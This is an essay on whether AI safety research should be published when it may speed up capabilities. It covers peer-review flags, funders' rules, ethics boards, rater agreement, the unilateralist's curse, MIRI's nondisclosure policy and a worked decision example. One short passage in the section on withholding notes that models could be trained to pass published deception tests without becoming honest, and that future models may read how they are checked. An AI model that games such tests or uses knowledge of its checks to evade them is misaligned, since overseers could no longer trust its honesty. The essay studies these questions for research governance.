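Authors know things that reviewers won't learn from the paper, such as whether one of the variations they tried raised a benchmark score. They can also change direction before the project produces anything risky. But they benefit from a favourable verdict, and the question is vague enough for them to reach one. A commenter argued in a discussion of Nate Soares's argument about sequential research that most of the ways a result could help alignment lie in the future, so its author can argue for almost any conclusion and will want to conclude that the work does good on balance.

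Soares thinks that most research people defend as helping alignment more than capabilities does more harm than good. He is much more positive about some theoretical research on the foundations of agency, though he accepts that it might also advance capabilities. His institute, MIRI, was known for this kind of work, so an outsider could accuse him of motivated reasoning too. But the accusation doesn't show that anyone's estimate is wrong. An author with a motive to call a side effect small will often be right, because most side effects probably are small.

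Hobbhahn and Chan advise researchers who are unsure about a result to ask someone more senior. A senior colleague has seen more results and knows more about who might use them, and can also reassure beginners, since Hobbhahn and Chan think a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do much harm. But the colleague may be a co-author, or may run the group that will get credit for the paper. The answer also depends heavily on which senior person the researcher asks.

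### How far informed people disagree

In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan asked several alignment researchers whether people should publish mechanistic interpretability research. A contributor identified only as Richard thought that publishing almost all of it was clearly good and that the safety community had much bigger things to worry about. Neel Nanda also wanted a large, open field. He cared more about which projects researchers choose than about publication rules, because he thought a project whose results would do harm was probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper agreed that it may often be good to avoid such projects.

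Others wanted much more caution. A contributor identified as Lucius thought that detecting deception properly would require roughly enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, so he wanted organisations to start vetting one another and agreeing on confidentiality before they had anything to keep secret. Soares's ideal was a large interpretability community that shares its results only among its members and promises not to use them to advance capabilities.

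These were invited opinions, so the reasons given are more informative than the number of people on each side. Nanda and Lucius make nearly the same forecast, that interpretability will help capability as well as safety once researchers get good at it, but Nanda opposes secrecy while Lucius wants to prepare for it. Their disagreement seems to be more about how much the safety benefit depends on openness, so a better forecast of the side effect might not settle it.

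Two commenters thought Anthropic's research on transformer circuits, which includes the induction-heads study, was excellent, but they disagreed about whether publishing it was good. One thought publication had probably been quite harmful because it had inspired attempts to improve architectures, such as Hyena, and would have preferred to recruit researchers through invitation-only workshops. The other thought that attracting many good researchers to interpretability could be a huge benefit. They reached opposite verdicts even though the paper was already out and they knew of a capability project that had drawn on it. If several teams have the same result and any of them can publish it, the most optimistic team decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

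### Knowing the frontier and having no stake in it

To tell a frontier gain from a catch-up gain, a judge has to know what the leading laboratories already use. Staff at these laboratories know this, but mostly only about their own company. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish, which is incomplete and can be hard to check. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) collected 80 papers by leading companies but could not include their unpublished research. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts. Reviewers would need the jailbreaks and the scoring rules to check this claim, but companies typically disclose neither.

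Laboratory staff have the missing knowledge, but their interests make their advice hard to interpret. Suppose an outside safety team shows an unpublished training trick to an engineer at a leading laboratory. The laboratory may already use the trick, or it may learn it from this meeting. In both cases, the company benefits if its rivals don't learn the trick, so the engineer has a commercial reason to advise against publication. The engineer may also be unable to say "we already have this", because that would reveal a trade secret.

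Other commercial interests favour publication. A company may hope that outsiders will improve a published method for free, or its staff may want AI to progress faster. The safety team therefore can't correct the advice by assuming that laboratory staff are always biased in the same direction.

Casper thought that people who work on risky things should have no stake in the profits. The same rule could apply to judges, but people usually learn about the frontier through the same job that gives them the stake. Someone who leaves a laboratory and sells their shares knows what it was doing when they left, but that knowledge will soon be out of date if closed models stay only a few months ahead of open ones. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent them from using it. Giving up the profits also doesn't remove other motives, such as an academic's desire for citations.

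It would help if laboratory staff said whether their company already uses a technique and whether it works on large models, and people without a financial stake decided what follows from those answers. A board could ask several laboratories and report only whether at least one of them had the technique, so no company would have to reveal its own position. The board would still have trouble detecting a false answer. This problem is smaller for catch-up gains, because outsiders can examine open models and published training methods.

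### Peer reviewers

Several conferences that ask authors for impact statements also let reviewers flag ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what authors do after their work is flagged. They found 2,498 flagged submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) between 2022 and 2026. Most were rejected or withdrawn, and the team traced 446 of those to a later public version.

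| Change related to the concern | Resubmissions |
|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 |
| Mainly a change of wording or framing | 153 |
| A change in methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17% of the authors changed how they did the research. Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. If each reviewer has a 25% chance of noticing a problem, a new panel of three will miss it 42% of the time (0.75³). Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethical questions before the experiments are finished.

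The study may understate the effect of flags, because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned. It also covers concerns such as privacy and discrimination, not capability side effects. Late review would probably work even less well for capability side effects. Reviewers can address a privacy concern by asking the authors to remove names from a dataset, but if they worry that a finding will help capability researchers, they can do little except ask the authors to leave it out. By then, the authors may already have posted it online.

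### Funders

Funders can act before a project has produced anything that could leak, but they have to rely partly on what applicants tell them. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that grant criteria tend to emphasise public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention possible harms.

Some funders of AI safety research have rules about capability work. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*, work that raises the general competence of AI systems counts as existential safety research only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. Interpretability research counts to the extent that it helps people work out whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in new situations.

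This definition could stop an applicant from relabelling ordinary capability work as safety work. It does much less to prevent side effects, because it depends on the research's purpose. A project with a convincing safety plan would qualify even if it also gave every developer a large efficiency gain.

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people. Under its principle of differential progress, research should do more to advance abilities that make cooperation more likely than abilities that are also useful for deception or coercion. For example, understanding other agents better may help an agent both cooperate with them and manipulate them. The principle compares helpful abilities with potentially harmful ones, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika compare safety with general capability, so a project could do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

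The Cooperative AI Foundation also tries not to fund work that would soon happen anyway, so it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results (*Research Grants 2025*, 2025). This should exclude some projects with obvious uses in capability research. But favoring neglected work can also make a side effect worse, because a result speeds up capability research more when nobody else was about to get it.

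The foundation's trustees include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its advisers include a researcher at OpenAI. These people may know a lot about frontier AI, but their employers could benefit from some of the research. Hammond (2026), in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, also lists Google DeepMind as a partner in a joint call for proposals. The foundation gives external reviewers an important role when one of its own advisers, affiliates or contractors applies for money. That addresses favouritism towards applicants but not an employer's interest in the results.

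None of these published rules sets a numerical limit like the correlation threshold Kapelko proposed for grants, so reviewers have to use their judgment.

### Ethics boards and independent committees

Stanford University has tied some AI research funding to a separate review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe this Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply to a large AI funding programme submit a short statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The programme chooses proposals on merit, then a panel from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reads the statements of the likely winners and may ask for changes. The programme makes the final decision, but it releases the money only after the review is complete.

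In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on every large proposal and on 29% of the small ones. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drew on five years' experience with the process to recommend that the US National Science Foundation include ethical reflection in its grants.

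A board that can delay funding probably has more influence than a reviewer of a finished paper, but the 58% isn't comparable to the 17% for conference flags. The 58% comes from researchers' reports about themselves, and they may have wanted to please a board that would review their next grant. Nishi and colleagues got the 17% by comparing two versions of each paper. Bernstein and colleagues also didn't measure whether the design changes made any project less harmful.

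Early review also has a drawback, because the board sees a plan rather than a result. A panel reviewing the induction-heads study in advance would have read a proposal to investigate how transformers learn from context. It might have recognised that the subject was relevant to capability, but it could not have known what the researchers would find. A board for capability side effects would also need different expertise from the Stanford panel, which most often raised harms to minority groups, the range of people consulted, dual use and the representativeness of data.

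*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a committee that would meet when someone wants to restrict access to part of a safety study. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer independent of the study, and at least one outside expert in the subject. Where the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but claims about reducing catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer. Members would sign a public log, and appeals would go to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original decision. Authors would also have to disclose any access to models or computing power that outsiders lack.

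This arrangement brings together people with inside knowledge and people with more independence, but it has two weaknesses as a check on capability side effects. The committee meets only to consider a restriction, so a researcher who sees no problem with a result would never have to bring it to the committee. The committee also starts by asking who could misuse the material and how, which suits a new jailbreak much better than an insight any company could legitimately use to build a stronger model.

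### How often raters agree

A board's decisions would be somewhat arbitrary if different members would classify the same paper differently. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if two raters each label 20% of papers as safety, they will agree on 68% of papers by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.53.

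That is about the level in *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), where one person and two language models sorted 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology. "Machine Ethics & Safety" was one of the two labels they disagreed on most. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), people and AI models rated the relevance of 280 papers, and in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged the points made in peer reviews. Navaie and a second coder scored three alignment papers on eight research practices, such as releasing code and testing claims independently.

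| Raters | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A person and each of two AI models | Whether a paper is about machine ethics and safety | 0.53 and 0.51 |
| Two people | How relevant a paper is | 0.31 |
| A person and an AI model | How relevant a paper is | −0.01 to 0.17 |
| Pairs of scientists | How significant a reviewer's point is | 0.31 |
| Two coders | How well a paper follows eight research practices | 0.79 |

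The last figure is the highest, but it comes from only 24 pairs of scores. Navaie's scoring rules also mostly cover things a reader can look up in the paper. A capability side effect depends on what other people will do later, so judging it is probably more like judging relevance or significance, on which raters agreed much less.

Differing definitions also cause disagreement. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) identified safety papers by matching keywords and then filtering the results with a language model. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) had language models assign each paper one main category from written definitions, with a separate category for the reliability of narrow or deployed systems. The two schemes largely agreed about ethics papers. But of 1,882 papers that one scheme labelled as safety, the other labelled only 27.3% as safety and 32.1%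 as general machine learning. The schemes used different definitions, so this disagreement isn't evidence that either labelled papers carelessly. But a funder's choice of definition could change whether it approves many proposals.

*RAFT* (2021), a set of text-classification tasks, includes a rule that comes closer to separating safety from capability. A paper counts as safety research on transformative AI only if it was motivated by concern about such systems and has substantial safety content, "not just AI capabilities". *RAFT* acknowledges that judging motivation is subjective. The rule also wouldn't identify side effects, since the induction-heads study would meet both conditions.

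No known study has asked different kinds of judges to rate the same papers for capability side effects. In such a study, simple percentages of agreement would be as misleading as simple percentages are in a test of forecasts. Suppose two raters each flag 2 papers out of 100 as dangerous, with no overlap. They agree on 96% of the papers, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is slightly below zero.

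AI models could make these ratings cheaply, and a team could consult one at every stage of a project. Models can already predict the results of some experiments better than chance, but that is a narrower task. In the study of literature reviews, the models' ratings were less spread out than people's, which is a drawback when the task is to pick out a few exceptional papers. If a leading laboratory runs the model, the team may have to send its unpublished result to one of the companies most able to use it.

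## Withholding or delaying publication

The team that finds a result has to decide who sees it, no matter who judges its side effects. Hobbhahn and Chan described four levels of release in 2023, ordered by audience size.

| Level | Who reads it | What the authors gain |
|---|---|---|
| Private document | A few people the authors trust to keep it confidential, rarely including newcomers | Feedback from researchers on similar problems |
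| Specialist forum, such as LessWrong | Mostly people who care about AI safety, though anyone can look | Public discussion, but usually no academic credit |
| arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review | Machine learning researchers in general | Recognition as academic work |
| Conference | The largest and most varied audience | Prestige and citations |

Authors can't fully control how widely their work spreads. Neel Nanda's work on how networks suddenly learn to generalise reached many academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

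Authors can also delay a paper, which helps most when somebody else is about to find the same result. In the hypothetical example of the training trick, other developers would have found it in six months, so a six-month delay would remove the whole head start that publication would give them. If nobody else would find a result, a delay mostly postpones the harm. By Rohin Shah's rule, a capability gain brings dangerous systems closer by the same number of days whether it comes early or late, so a six-month delay saves no time unless those systems arrive in the meantime. The delay does give authors time to look for uses they missed.

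Researchers can also publish a result but leave out some details. This works if the risky part is separate from the part that safety researchers need. For example, a team could describe a deception detector but withhold an unrelated trick that made it cheaper to train. Omitting details from the induction-heads study would have done little to limit its effect on capabilities, because the designers of H3 used its main finding.

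### The case for withholding

A team that is unsure about a result's side effects has a reason to delay publication, because it can still publish later but can't make a published result private again. Readers download papers, archives copy web pages, and someone who remembers the idea can rebuild the method.

Hobbhahn and Chan also argue that most people in machine learning either want to improve capabilities or have careers that reward them for doing so, and that a conference paper reaches far more of these people than alignment researchers. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, so sharing a document privately can preserve much of that benefit. They recommend showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing work with low potential widely.

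A team might withhold a test for deception even if the test adds nothing to anyone's capabilities. If the team publishes it, developers may train their models to pass it without making them honest. Future models may also read descriptions of how people check them.

### What secrecy costs

Hobbhahn and Chan still thought publication was good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on one another's results. Newcomers and people without connections can't read private documents, and they need to publish to get noticed. Organisations need to publish to convince grantmakers and academics that their work is serious. Authors also check a paper more carefully when they expect strangers to read it.

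Secrecy hides failures as well as successes. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, nobody really knows what MIRI's staff tried in some research areas or whether it worked. If five groups each spend six months on an approach that another group has already found useless, they waste a combined two and a half years.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that withholding also keeps safety research from the people who build the most advanced systems. Working out how to build an aligned general intelligence requires understanding how to build a general intelligence. Researchers who avoid everything with implications for capability may therefore avoid the work most likely to succeed.

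Steven Byrnes agreed in the comments that these costs were real, but thought researchers should weigh them case by case. He thought one clear case for keeping an idea private was when people would have to discover it anyway before they could build AGI. He can keep thinking about such an idea, and discuss it freely once somebody else publishes it. Keeping it private avoids speeding anyone up, but other safety researchers lose the chance to prepare for the idea before capability researchers have it.

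Nanda advises researchers to avoid projects whose results would be too harmful to publish. A researcher funded by MIRI described a similar practice of making most work public and dropping any line of inquiry that seemed likely to increase risk. This is good advice when researchers can see the risk at the start, but Nanda accepts that they often can't. A team that notices the danger halfway through still has to decide what to do with its findings.

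He also worries that fear of publishing makes newcomers anxious and drives some out of the field. One beginner wrote a set of checks for researchers to apply before publishing, but later endorsed it less strongly. The beginner had been too inexperienced to judge how dangerous a result was, and thought that trying never to advance capabilities, even slightly or indirectly, had slowed their progress.

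### When several teams hold the same result

A decision to withhold works only if everyone who has the result makes the same decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group of well-meaning people who each decide alone whether to act. Each makes an unbiased but imperfect estimate of the value of acting, and someone acts if any estimate is above zero.

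Suppose five teams have the same finding, and publishing it would have a net value of −1. The teams estimate that value at −2.1, −1.6, −1.0, −0.5 and +0.2. Their average estimate is correct, and four of the five would keep the finding private. But the fifth publishes it, so the finding becomes public despite the other four teams' caution.

If a single estimate comes out above zero with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent teams publishes is

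1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%.

| Teams with the result | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

Each team can correct for this without talking to the others, by asking what the result is probably worth if every other team has decided against publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a team's estimate should be before the team publishes, assuming that true values are centred on zero and vary as much as the errors do. The threshold is 0.54 for two teams and 1 for four. With four teams, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance that someone publishes the harmful finding from 50% to about 9%. At least one team would still publish a finding worth +1 about 94% of the time.

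Giving every reviewer a veto leads to too little being published, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides for everyone. If four reviewers can each veto a paper whose publication is worth +1, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them will wrongly block it.

A simpler remedy is to let one person decide. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses the tallest member of the group as its example. That person may be wrong, but the decision no longer depends on the highest of several estimates. Deferring to an institution is more practical. The paper describes a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen submissions for information especially open to misuse, after two studies had raised fears about biological weapons. No known institution screens safety research for its capability side effects.

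The numbers in the table depend on teams making errors independently. Safety researchers read the same forums and talk to the same people, so their errors are probably correlated. If so, adding more teams raises the chance of a mistaken publication by less than the table suggests, but consulting other teams is also less likely to reveal a mistake, since they may share it.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that history doesn't clearly favour deferring to the group either, and the inventors of the model concede this. One of their own examples is hard to judge. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. At first he told nobody, though he assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off Britain's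 atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

### Nondisclosure at MIRI

MIRI is the best-known safety group to have made secrecy its normal practice. In its *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings.

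MIRI was trying to replace confused ideas about alignment with precise ones, and could not tell what else the precise ideas might lead to. Soares thought they might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. This makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and if MIRI's ideas were similar, it should share them as widely as possible. They might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the invention of machine learning. In that case, publishing them might do harm many years later, so he argued for long delays.

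He also thought secrecy helped people think. Some researchers had been avoiding whole areas because they hadn't yet worked out whether ideas there would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. These researchers expected the policy to help, which may have influenced their reports, but it is plausible that they thought more freely because they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its consequences only before releasing it widely.

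MIRI expected withholding its research to have substantial drawbacks, including more difficulty in recruiting, less feedback from outsiders and less evidence to show donors. The longer it waited to publish, the more likely someone else would waste effort rediscovering its results. It thought it could accept these drawbacks because funding had become less of a constraint and other groups were already doing outreach.

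*Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* gives a less favourable view from inside a later project. Kwa reports that Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas about AI even from the project's own researchers, because they were close to capability insights. Soares thought good researchers could manage without them, and that the project's chance of success was too small to justify the risk. The team was also inexperienced, and Kwa would have liked more concrete problems to work on.

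Kwa concluded that the group had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). The group feared that a way of thinking useful for both alignment and capability would spread from MIRI to other alignment researchers, and from them to OpenAI. Kwa thought the group didn't have enough evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

This is one person's account of one project. Byrnes noted that he couldn't tell who was right without knowing the secrets, and any outsider has the same problem because the policy keeps that evidence private. The secrecy may have prevented serious harm if MIRI's private ideas were powerful, but otherwise it mainly slowed the research.

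### Leake's proposal to stop publishing

In 2024, the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake asked people to stop posting ideas and research about AI in public. She argued that far more people were trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and that they had far more money, so almost anything useful to both groups would help the builders more. She added that drawing attention to an idea could make things worse even if it was already public, and that one person's small effect still mattered because the overall danger depends on many small effects.

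Leake wanted trusted alignment researchers to share their work privately, but admitted that they had no infrastructure for it. In the discussion that followed, she exempted most research into what goals an AI system should have, as well as subjects such as decision theory. She said she mainly wanted people to think carefully about whether to publish, because many did so by default.

One participant replied with a rough calculation. More than ten times as many people seemed to be working on capability as on safety, so if every safety researcher switched to capability research, they would speed it up by less than 10%. If they stopped publishing instead, safety research might slow by 50%.

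The 50% was only a supposition, but Christiano's model can be used to estimate how large a slowdown would outweigh the benefit of withholding research. At the top of his range, side effects cancel 10% of the value of safety research. Even if withholding publication across the whole field removed all of these side effects, it would be worthwhile only if it slowed safety research by less than 10%. Lost feedback and duplicated work could easily slow it by more than that. Someone objected that safety research can help capability disproportionately, as RLHF did when it made language models into useful products. Exceptional results like that deserve close scrutiny, but they are a weak reason to withhold ordinary results.

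Other replies discussed whether such secrecy could work. One commenter argued that a community big enough to compete with the leading laboratories would also attract spies, and that splitting it into small cells would leave too little discussion to solve the problem. Commenters suggested an encrypted forum, and a forum that logs who opens each post and blocks accounts that open suspiciously many. Such a log might discourage people from copying everything, but a trusted reader could still photograph the screen.

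Another participant thought the real disagreement was about whether existing alignment research helps at all. Anyone who thinks it is mostly capability research under another name should want researchers to stop doing it, not just stop publishing it, while anyone who thinks it is useful needs a specific reason to withhold a particular result.

### Commercial secrecy and safety secrecy

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. This was the clearest recent change in publication policy at a leading laboratory, and it had little to do with safety. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company now releasing the papers that introduced the transformer,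 according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

DeepMind reportedly held back research that showed Google's models doing worse than others. It also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. By Berkowitz's summary in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that researchers learn early from the rules what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

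Secrecy for commercial reasons can have some of the same effects as secrecy for safety. In *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, Soares praised DeepMind for attracting less attention to its capability research, and advised people who insist on doing such research to do it where it will stay private. A six-month embargo lasts about as long as the lag between closed and open models, so it could noticeably slow developers trying to catch up.

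A company that withholds a method for commercial reasons can still use it immediately in its own next model. The embargo makes it harder for competitors to catch up, but it doesn't stop that company from advancing the frontier. For secrecy to serve safety, the people who hold the result must also refrain from using it to build stronger systems, as Soares asked of the closed interpretability community he imagined.

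The two policies also lead to different papers being withheld. A company has a commercial reason to hide a flaw in its own model, even if the paper adds nothing to anyone's capability and would help outsiders judge how dangerous the model is. It may also be willing to publish a safety paper with a large capability side effect if that doesn't help its rivals. A company's publication record is therefore poor evidence of how it assesses capability side effects.

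Commercial secrecy may also spread knowledge by driving researchers to competitors. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that DeepMind's stricter publication rules coincided with worse staff losses. Researchers at Zeki, which supplied the data, think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. They may have had other reasons to leave, but each took some knowledge of DeepMind's methods to a competitor.

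Current practice among safety researchers is hard to document because groups that withhold results seldom announce it. Most of the known examples are of open publication. In 2026, Anthropic released the code for its automated alignment researchers, although a developer could use similar agents for capabilities research. CAIS relies on choosing projects that don't raise general capabilities, which is close to Nanda's advice. Navaie's committee for restricting access to parts of a study is still only a proposal.

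### A decision about one invented result

Suppose an interpretability team discovers how to tell whether a language model is recalling a fact or guessing. Safety researchers could use this to study honesty. The same finding suggests that parts of the network do nothing useful while the model guesses, which might let developers train models more cheaply.

The team estimates a 20% chance that developers would use the published finding, which would make dangerous systems arrive 10 days sooner, so the expected loss is 2 days. If the team shows the finding to only 20 trusted people, it expects a one-in-five chance of a leak, which reduces the expected loss to 0.4 days. The table gives the benefits in days of the whole field's safety research, and C is the number of those days needed to make up for one day lost.

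| Choice | Safety benefit | Expected days lost | Net value if C = 1 | If C = 10 | If C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at a conference | 30 | 2 | 28 | 10 | −10 |
| Show 20 trusted people | 12 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 8 | 4 |
| Tell nobody | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Publication is the best option if C is below about 11, limited circulation if C is between 11 and 25, and silence if C is above 25. At Christiano's value of 10, publication is better by only 2 days. If the chance that developers use the finding were 25% rather than 20%, limited circulation would be better, since it would be worth 7 days and publication 5.

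The team should first check whether it can separate the two parts of the finding. Suppose it publishes the method for detecting guesses but leaves out the observation about idle parts of the network, and this reduces the safety benefit to 25 days and the chance of use to 5%. The expected loss is then half a day, and the net value at C = 10 is 20 days, twice the value of publishing everything.

If the parts can't be separated, the team can circulate the finding privately for three months, ask readers to look for capability uses, and publish if they find none. Suppose the delay reduces the benefit of publication from 30 days to 27, and the readers would recognise half of the cases in which developers could use the finding.

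| What happens | Chance | Net value if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have no use for it, and the team publishes | 80% | 27 |
| Readers find a use, and it stays private | 10% | 12 − 20 = −8 |
| Readers miss a use, and the team publishes | 10% | 27 − 100 = −73 |

The average is 13.5 days, compared with 10 for publishing immediately. The −8 comes from the one-in-five chance of a leak, which now matters more because the finding is known to be usable. Waiting is worthwhile here only because the readers can discover something that changes the decision. If they had no chance of spotting a use, the delay would just lose 3 days of safety benefit.

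The calculation also assumes that nobody else has the finding. If another team plans to publish it next month, withholding it would delay its release by at most a month. The team considering withholding would do better to contact the other one, share what it knows about the side effect, and try to agree on what to leave out.
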